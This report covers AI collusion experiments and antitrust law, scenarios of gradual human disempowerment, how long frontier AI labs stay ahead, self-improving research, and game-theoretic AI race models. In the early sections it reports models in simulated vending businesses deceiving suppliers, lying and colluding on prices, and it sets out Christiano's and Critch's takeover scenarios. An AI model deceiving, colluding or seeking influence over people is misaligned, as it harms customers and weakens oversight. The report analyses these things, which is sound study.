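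American courts have so far focused instead on whether rivals share information. *Antitrust At Scale*, a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown dated 26 November 2026, describes two federal appeals court rulings within eleven months that both depended on whether an algorithm pools competitors' non-public data. In July 2026 one of these courts revived a lawsuit against casino hotels accused of feeding confidential prices into shared software. The court decided only that the claim was plausible enough to proceed. Mayer Brown sees no antitrust theory that would succeed against a pricing tool that works on each client's data separately.

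That leaves the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment largely outside the American rule, since each acted alone on prices anyone could see. The law applies more easily to the Arena cartels, because a model that proposes a minimum price to a rival is doing what human price-fixers do. European regulators have broader powers than American ones, and can act against coordinated conduct or an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. British guidance on consumer law makes firms entirely responsible for what their AI agents do, and Mayer Brown expects antitrust authorities across Europe to take a similar line.

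### How much a simulated shop can show

The vending tests show that some current models will deceive and collude when an instruction to make money doesn't rule this out. The tests are a poor guide to how often this would happen in business, because simulated suppliers may accept a made-up quote that real ones would check, and no simulated judge imposes fines. The models were also under strong pressure. In the Arena, one model was told that agents that earned too little would be shut down, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation. This pressure makes the tests less unrealistic than it might seem, because anyone who runs a real business could give a model the same instruction, and a follower under financial pressure might do so.

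Manthorpe reported that Opus 4.6 also worked out that it was in a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model may cheat more freely than it would in a real shop if it believes nobody can get hurt, or behave better than usual if it suspects a safety test.

Running a business well is still difficult for these systems. In the original test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), one run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed after about eighteen simulated days. The model mistakenly treated its orders as delivered, could not restock the machine and announced that the business was closing. Models have improved greatly since, but four of the five agents tested in *AutoVend* (2026) did worse than a simple rule for ordering stock. That test involved managing a whole network of machines, with a shared warehouse and a charge for every restocking visit.

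Running a business with real customers is harder still. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had Claude run a small shop in the company's office for about a month, and reported that it came close to success but failed in curious ways. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up businesses and run them in the real world. Together, fifteen of these businesses made twelve sales and lost $2,742. Systems that cannot yet run a small business at a profit are not about to take over the economy through commercial skill alone. But because these systems perform so poorly, the experiments cannot test the more serious worry, which is about systems that run companies better than people do.

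### From one shop to a whole economy

That worry rests on argument more than experiment. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano observes that machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can measure. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, or to make people say they are satisfied than to improve their lives. Profit is one such measure, and it reflects the value a company provides reasonably well while cheating is difficult. As systems get better, Christiano expects more of the profit to come from manipulating customers and influencing regulators. Investors would see their wealth rise on paper while losing real control over it.

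He also warns of a more abrupt danger, that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well because good behaviour gains them more of it. If many such systems hold important positions, a war or a natural disaster could set off a chain of failures that people cannot reverse. This danger requires much stronger assumptions about what training produces. The vending results do not bear on it directly, because a model that lies about the price of soda after being told to make money is following an order, though badly, rather than seeking influence for its own sake.

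Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes how people could lose control without any single system trying to seize it. In his story of a "production web", ordinary competition does most of the work:

1. **Advice.** Companies buy software that studies their finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers can still say no.
2. **Management.** The advice is good, so managers let the software direct their staff, and eventually it replaces jobs up to the chief executive. A company that keeps people in charge answers more slowly and loses deals. The people who could have said no have gone.
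3. **Trade.** Automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing prefer one another as partners because they negotiate faster. Together they can soon make nearly everything they need, so firms run by people can no longer restrain them by refusing to supply them.
4. **Labour.** One company produces software that improves the management software. Robots and programs replace the remaining workers, who leave with generous payments. Nobody inside can now strike, resign in protest or explain how the company works.
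5. **Money.** Banks are too slow for these companies, so they settle their accounts in digital currencies of their own. Auditors lose the trail of transactions.
6. **Law.** Goods are abundant and cheap, so it is hard to show a court that consumers have suffered. Board members themselves cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content.
7. **Dependence.** By the time people agree that something is wrong, the companies provide their basic needs and have well-defended facilities. Production then uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and clean water.

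The companies in Critch's scenario loosely maximise production rather than profit, but each one takes the early steps for profit. If a board refused at step 2, the main effect would be that its customers moved to a competitor. For the same reason, removing one reckless company would change little.

The story is least believable where it requires governments not to intervene. At step 5, a state could refuse to recognise debts in a currency it cannot audit, or cut off a company's electricity, and states have usually guarded their power over money and tax. The last step also requires companies to be able to resist force. The earlier steps are more believable because they require only a series of good commercial decisions.

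Aligning each system with its owners would not be enough to prevent this, even though shareholders need water too. It would help with the manipulation that Christiano describes, because an honest system would tell its owners what was happening. But the externality would remain, because each company's owners bear only a small part of the damage to the water supply. The owners would also need a rule that binds every company.

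*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. People influence these institutions partly by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions need them to function. A company needs workers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, this second kind of influence weakens, even though people keep all their formal rights. The paper compares this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers have less need to please their citizens. Automated companies could also use their wealth to shape politics and public opinion, which would make the loss harder to reverse.

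### What still holds a company back

Companies pursued profit long before AI existed, and most do not ruin the people around them. Laws, customers and staff limit what they do, and one could reasonably expect the same limits to apply to a company full of AI systems. How well each limit would hold depends on how much it relies on people doing the work.

The restraint that staff provide is the most vulnerable to automation. A cartel among ordinary companies needs people to run it, and any of them may refuse or report it. According to Mayer Brown, the American government has offered rewards for tips about cartels since January 2026, in a programme worth up to $1 million. An automated pricing department has no staff who could refuse to take part or claim a reward for reporting.

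A model can do some of what a principled employee does. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But its developer decides whether to train for such refusals, and the owner of an open-weight model can train them away. Companies also employ many different people, whereas thousands of copies of one model are likely to share the same flaw. However, models leave more evidence than people do. Andon Labs caught several lies by reading the models' reasoning, and investigators could do the same with a company's records. This would work only if the company has to keep those records and the written reasoning still fairly reflects why the model acted.

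Customers will keep punishing products they can recognise as bad. They offer less protection against AI systems that are better at deceiving them, as El and Zou's human test suggests, although buyers may use their own AI systems to check claims and compare prices. Customers' power also depends on having money to spend, which most people get from wages. Companies that mainly sell to one another have less reason to care what the public thinks. Customers would lose this power only after AI had replaced a large share of human work, and in 2026 AI developers are still competing hard for human customers.

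At first, the law weakens less than other restraints. A fine reduces profit whether a person or a program broke the rule, and a system that really maximises profit should respond to a large and likely enough fine at least as reliably as a human manager. Prison can deter an owner or an executive, but not the software. A small or unlikely fine is just another cost. If price-fixing earns 18, honest trading earns 10 and the fine is 20, a system that maximises expected profit will obey the law only if the chance of paying the fine exceeds 40%.

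Regulators therefore have to get better at detecting violations as the systems get better at hiding them. They are beginning to use AI for this, and the European Commission already uses it to detect collusion. But much of what investigators know about companies has come from employees and unhappy customers, so as those sources disappear, regulators would have to rely more on compulsory records and inspections. Governments can impose these while companies still depend on their courts, banks and power supplies. That would be harder after the middle steps of Critch's story, when much of the economy and tax revenue already depends on the companies that governments need to inspect.

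## How long does the first developer's lead last?

On public tests, the leading American company usually stays ahead of its closest rival for a few months at most. Chinese developers reach the same level about six months to a year later than the Americans. These gaps are hard to measure precisely and may change once AI systems do much of the research.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has held it for nearly as long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 held it for just over three months. Between February 2024 and July 2026, first place changed hands seventeen times, and the median time at the top was about seven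 weeks.

That count includes cases where a company overtook its own model, so it makes companies' leads look shorter than they are. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts twelve changes of lead between laboratories, or one every two and a half to three months since GPT-4 lost first place.

Some of these changes are probably noise. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals about 26 days of progress. But the 90% confidence intervals for individual record-holders are about three to five points wide, or two and a half to four months of progress. For example, o1's interval, 140.9 to 143.7, overlaps that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which replaced it at the top. When two companies are only weeks apart, the index cannot reliably show which is ahead.

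The index also leaves out unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October 2026, and that all three are better than anything the public has seen. A follower that matches Anthropic's best public model may therefore still be months behind its best internal one. Other companies have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

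Chinese models trailed American ones by four to fourteen months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. A more recent estimate from 80,000 Hours, six and a half months, suggests that little has changed. Dario Amodei said in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, and a short lead makes the sacrifice look bigger, but his range fits Epoch's measurements.

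The Chinese gap could be wider than the one measured by test scores, because developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI notes some evidence of this among open-weight models, and most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Anyone can download those models, so seven months is also a rough estimate of how long a company with no research of its own must wait to use abilities that only the leader once had.

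### How followers catch up

A follower can discover the leader's methods independently. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024. Its o1 took first place on Epoch's index in December, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it three and a half months later, on 31 March 2025. OpenAI's o3 regained first place sixteen days after that. Rivals who see that an approach works don't have to spend money on the alternatives, but they still have to run their own experiments to find the details.

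More efficient algorithms help followers that have less computing power. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A follower with a third of the leader's computing power could then match today's best model in a year, and one with a ninth could do so in two years. Catching up this way is slow, and the leader can use the same improvements to move further ahead.

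Staff who change employers take knowledge with them, including which ideas failed after expensive tests. That knowledge could save a follower months of experiments, almost as soon as it hires them. Confidentiality agreements slow this transfer, as does dividing a project so that few people know the whole method.

Published research reaches every follower at once, which gives companies a reason to keep results secret. Anthropic let the non-profit evaluator METR study its internal research for eleven weeks, then kept most of the evidence METR had found most informative out of the public version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic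 co-founder Sam McCandlish said explaining the speed-up would risk giving rivals a roadmap. Rivals can still learn from the public version that using AI for research is worthwhile.

Followers can begin distillation on the day the leader releases a product, by sending it a large number of questions and training their own models on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account on average, so each account could pass for an ordinary customer. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is only Anthropic's account, and it does not establish how much the three companies' models improved as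 a result.

Anthropic responded by looking for suspicious patterns of use, checking accounts more strictly and sharing warning signs with other developers. In September 2025, it had already banned companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, said that no other frontier developer had gone as far. But a ban does little against someone who opens an account under a false name. Followers can distil only models that they can query, so they cannot use distillation to copy the leader's unreleased models. Keeping a model off the market is therefore the surest protection, but the developer loses the revenue from selling it.

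Stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) is the fastest way to catch up. A thief who copies the files gets the leader's abilities at once, including those of a model that nobody outside the company has used. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The thief doesn't get the methods for training the next model, but a stolen model that is good at AI research can help to rediscover them.

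Computing power is the slowest input to copy because a follower has to order chips, build data centres and connect them to a power supply, while its competitors wait for the same suppliers. Even the leader has to wait, since most of Anthropic's commitments for computing power fall due more than a year from now. Every other way of catching up also requires chips, whether to test ideas, train on distilled answers or run a stolen model for many users.

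Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. This is the main argument for export controls. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, and ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about US-China competition as beyond question. That is a fair reason to be wary of Anthropic's policy advice, but chips are harder to copy than ideas, whatever the company's motives.

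### Would self-improvement widen the lead?

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could turn a short lead into a large difference in ability. If the leader is four months ahead when its systems become good enough to make progress five times as fast, it will make 20 months' worth of normal progress before the follower reaches the same point.

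What happens to the lead next depends on whether the follower speeds up too. The table gives each developer's position in months of normal progress from the starting point.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower that also speeds up | Follower that never speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 40 | 20 | 4 |

The follower that speeds up reaches the leader's month-4 level at month 8, so the lead is still four months. But the gap in ability is five times as large as at the start, which could matter a great deal if the two systems were attacking and defending the same computer networks. The follower that never speeds up falls further behind every month. At month 8, it would need another three years at normal speed to reach the leader's month-8 level.

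A follower could also close the gap quickly. If it stole the leader's model at month 4, it would gain 20 months of progress in one step. And if the leader ran out of improvements, a follower on the same path would catch up four months later.

#### The case for a software-driven acceleration

The research group Forethought has argued that better software could keep accelerating AI progress even if the supply of chips stopped growing. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, and they then improve the software further. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, which works against this acceleration.

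Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, and every doubling also doubles the speed of research. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the next takes 9 months and the one after that takes less than 7, so progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much work, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing the research.

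The best evidence so far comes from METR, which found that Anthropic's pace of development had doubled. METR compared progress on well-specified tasks with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the increase was 1.9 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. At double speed, a four-month lead equals eight months of progress at the earlier pace.

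Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling what each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic:

1. **Software:** Better software is only one source of progress, because training compute grows as well. To double the total pace, software would have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. **Labour:** Software research needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, or about four to nine times.
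3. **Harder problems:** Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra guesses that AI must now be multiplying researchers' work by about ten.

Anthropic's staff estimated twelve times in informal polls, though METR considers those answers very weak evidence. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

If Cotra is roughly right, a follower could not match the leader's speed-up by hiring. It would need AI systems nearly as good as the leader's internal ones and the computing power to use them. In the same simple model, a follower with equally good AI researchers but a quarter of the leader's computing power for experiments would improve its software only half as fast. So the lead would also grow when measured in calendar time, as it does over the slower follower in the table.

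#### Why the loop is not yet self-sustaining

AI at Anthropic still mostly assists people. METR heard that little of the acceleration comes from fully autonomous work, and McCandlish pointed to its conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A steady doubled pace also differs from the runaway process Forethought describes, in which the pace keeps rising. Cotra's third step implies that AI's contribution has to grow just to hold the pace at double. It may be growing fast enough to do that but not to raise the pace further.

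The doubling could be an overestimate. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the study and is not confident. Most of the evidence has been removed, so outsiders cannot check its judgement.

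Even so, the evidence has moved towards Forethought's position during 2026. Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* argued that AI was probably not helping researchers enough to explain the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model. In August, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* still described it as unclear how much automated research would speed up AI. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reported that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also reported that METR had concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

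None of this shows that Anthropic's lead has grown, because METR examined only one company. If OpenAI and Google are speeding up by similar amounts, the time separating the three companies has not changed. Their public releases still come close together. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November 2026, and by Thanksgiving OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. thezvi's *AI #196* also reports very positive early reactions to Google's Gemini Neon.

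### What a lead buys

The first developer can use its lead to take precautions. In early 2025, Amodei proposed using export controls to keep the United States two years ahead of China and devoting part of that time to safety, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. His November 2026 estimate of a six-to-twelve-month lead leaves much less time for that work.

Anthropic gave up some of its lead over American rivals by withholding Mythos from the public from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. During those months, selected partners used the model to find and fix security holes. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according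 to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The delay gave defenders a head start that they would have lost if a less careful company had released a similar model first.

A lead also gives a company influence over its competitors. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his "race to the top" works better when the safer company is in front. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the rest of the field, so using a lead this way may shorten it.

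If a company with a four-month lead delays its next model by six weeks, its lead shrinks to about two and a half months. If it then progressed at five times normal speed, it would be 12.5 months of normal progress ahead when the follower reached the same starting point, compared with 20 months without the delay. Anthropic's six-week delay probably shortens its lead by somewhat less than six weeks, because UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

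How much of its lead a developer loses by waiting six weeks also depends on how the follower catches up. A company that relies on distillation gains little from the delay, because it has nothing new to copy until the leader releases another model. This may be part of why thezvi thinks the American lead over China is more secure than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up. A rival American laboratory that makes its own discoveries can use all six weeks to catch up.

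## What do models and experiments of AI races show?

A leader that is a few months ahead can spend that time on safety, but models of AI races give different results on whether it will. In the best-known model, a longer lead makes the leader safer, while in one from September 2026 it can make the leader less willing to slow down. The results differ mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about how much a lead is worth and whether a rival would keep racing regardless. A few experiments have tested how people and AI systems behave in simple races, but they are too small and artificial to show which model is right.

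### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If the system doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

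A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if its competitor won has a high *e* even if it wishes the competitor well.

Suppose there are two teams, both know the leader's capability is higher by *D*, and the leader picks safety level *s*. The follower can either undercut the leader or let it win:

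1. To win, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*.
2. Its system then works with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so undercutting is worth about *s* − *D* to it.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's system works with probability *s* and the follower gets 1 − *e*. Conceding is therefore worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
4. So the follower undercuts when *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

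The leader can therefore afford a safety level of only *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than that. This is also the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a capability gap of 0.2, it produces these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

If the leader in the middle row chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4, which would be worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by conceding. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, winning and conceding would both be worth 0.2 to the follower, so it would have no reason to undercut.

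Doubling the lead reduces the risk by the same amount as halving the enmity. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.4 instead of 0.2 would also cut the risk from 80% to 60%. Nobody knows how much capability a real developer gives up for each unit of safety, so these percentages are not forecasts.

### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes µ as the difficulty of building the AI compared with the difficulty of making it fully safe. When µ is high, skill matters more than skipping precautions. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

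| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance helps because a small cut in safety changes the winner only if the two scores are almost equal. A team that doesn't know the scores will probably gain nothing from the cut, but it takes on extra risk whenever it would have won anyway. When capabilities are public, a close follower knows it could win by cutting safety, so the leader has to cut its own safety first. With two teams and µ at 2, the gap is small enough to force the leader to cut safety three-quarters of the time.

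With two teams, the risk when each knows only its own capability falls in between. Only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. As a result, adding teams can reduce the danger, though it usually increases it. If µ is 10, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because it becomes less likely that every team is weak.

Making every team's capability public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, and both µ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

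Real developers have both public and private information, since they can test one another's released models but not their unreleased ones. The race model suggests that a public test showing that two companies are level could make both less careful. However, it assumes that teams can use the information only to compete, not to reach an agreement or check that a rival is keeping one.

### What happens in a crowded market

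Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage mergers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that competition between more firms is more dangerous. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a disaster. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

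In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. This can be rational because a firm that drops out is still exposed to a disaster caused by someone else.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce the risk in one market and raise it in another, although it would delay AGI in both. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help under some conditions.

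The computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors treat the race as a long series of small decisions instead of one big one. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams choose in each round whether to develop safely or unsafely. They share a fixed market in proportion to their speed, and safe development costs extra. Later studies use a market worth 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed one and a half times the safe speed. Two teams then earn the following in each round:

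| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Team plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A team earns 1.4 more by playing Unsafe than by playing Safe, whatever its rival does. With five teams all playing Safe, each would receive 0.8 from the market and spend 1 on safety, losing 0.2 per round. Safety can therefore be unaffordable in a crowded market even when every team plays Safe.

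The model also includes a chance that customers find out about unsafe development and refuse the product. If this chance is below about 32%, a team still earns more per round by choosing Unsafe, whatever its rival does. Above about 58%, it always earns more by choosing Safe. In between, it earns more by choosing the opposite of its rival, because a careful team can take over the market of a careless one that gets caught. These thresholds don't count the large prize at the end of the race, which would make Unsafe more attractive.

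The model is evolutionary because teams tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a version in which teams that took risks lose everything they have earned if a disaster occurs, while careful teams and the public lose nothing. This version therefore leaves out the harm to outsiders that makes the deployment problem so hard.

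### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

A model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND gives some support to the idea that developers would slow down if the potential disaster were bad enough. According to Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the model starts with a prisoner's dilemma between two players, and cooperation becomes stable once the harm from the risk exceeds the advantage of moving first.

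This version of the prisoner's dilemma from the first section adds an expected loss of 3 for each side if one or both deploy. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A deploys** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

The added danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because 3 is better than 2. But if B deploys, A still prefers to deploy, because −2 is better than −3.

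Tan's model is about the second column, where the rival will deploy anyway. If the shared loss rose from 3 to 100, A would get −100 by holding back and −99 by deploying, instead of −3 and −2, and would still deploy. The size of the disaster doesn't affect A's decision because A suffers it either way.

In Tan's model, suppose a system has a 50% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1, a disaster would cost each of two players 10, and the winner takes the whole prize. Each player's expected loss from a disaster is 5 whichever of them deploys, so leading is better than following whenever half the prize exceeds the deployment cost of 1. A player will therefore deploy for any prize above 2, but expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is above 12. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If a disaster would cost each player 100, this range would stretch from 2 to 102.

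Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not launch its missiles can expect to survive as long as its enemy doesn't launch either. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the stronger the reason both sides have to hold back, whereas holding back in Tan's race offers no protection.

A player has more reason to hurry if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks the rival's system has only a 40% chance of being safe, deploying first cuts the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 1 to it. That covers the cost of deployment, so it would go ahead for a prize of almost any size. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it grows stronger the worse the player thinks a disaster would be.

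In this example, deployment benefits both players only if the prize is at least 22. Tan proposes two ways to make them wait until then. One is to make the deploying player liable for a further 20 if its system fails. The other is to guarantee the runner-up about 45% of the prize. Tan accepts that nobody could post enough collateral to cover the ruin of the world, so full liability could work only for smaller disasters.

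These results depend heavily on the assumption that if the player does not deploy, the rival will deploy at the same moment and with the same risk. In practice, a leader four months ahead could use some of that time to make its system safer. Tan accepts that a leader can reasonably wait if monitoring shows that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. So the suicide region describes the end of a close race much better than the situation of a company with a comfortable lead.

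### A race with no finishing line

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms without assuming that either wins. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's AI is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

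The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to start racing from the safety level. In one of the paper's examples, safety research moves at half the maximum speed, and the hazard has two cutoffs:

- **Below 0.5:** the firms cannot keep to the pace of safety research for good, because growth is worth more to them than the danger they avoid.
- **Between 0.5 and 1:** both racing and pacing (keeping to the speed of safety research) are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
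- **Above 1:** pacing is stable and racing forever is not. A leader does better by slowing for a while even if its rival never will.

This result is more hopeful than it may seem, because even firms that care only about their own profits can choose to pace themselves if the danger to those profits is large enough. Faster safety research also helps. If it moved at 90% of the maximum speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms would give up much less growth by keeping to its pace.

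In the middle range, whether a firm with a small lead does better by racing or slowing down depends on how its rival responds. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and a firm with a lead of 0.1 has just reached the safety level. Relative to its current profit, racing on is worth 0.345. Slowing down is worth about 0.370 if the rival catches up and then also keeps to the safe pace, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing.

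The same formulas imply that a bigger lead makes slowing down less attractive, because the leader's advantage would shrink for longer before the rival caught up and slowed down too. Once the lead exceeds about 0.29, racing forever is worth more to the leader than slowing down at once, even if the rival would cooperate after catching up. This applies only in the middle range of the hazard. When the hazard is above 1, a leader at the safety level slows down however far ahead it is.

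Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain in this model, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators follow their internal work. Armstrong and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite about information.

### When people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of Han's race on people recruited online. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round, with the payoffs shown above. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.

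A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The risk rose with how often they had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who had done so in every round.

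From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%, a modest difference that was only just statistically significant. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict Unsafe play.

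The evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for comparison predicts a much larger change. When the better strategies spread quickly, the most successful one at 10% is to always play Unsafe. At 60% it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Two players using this last strategy would never play Unsafe. The researchers could match people's behaviour only by adding a lot of randomness to the model.

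The way the game calculates risk may explain part of this. If two players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 units. If one plays Unsafe once, it wins outright and earns 110.4. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so that player can still expect about 99 units. A high maximum therefore does little to deter the first Unsafe move, at least against a rival who doesn't retaliate.

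Players seemed to respond more to each other than to the maximum risk. In the main analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. But this finding was exploratory, as the researchers had not predicted it. Their preregistered analysis also allowed for some pairs playing Unsafe more often in general. In that analysis, the odds were only about a third higher, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057, where the usual limit is 0.05).

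The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker still. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This difference was just significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

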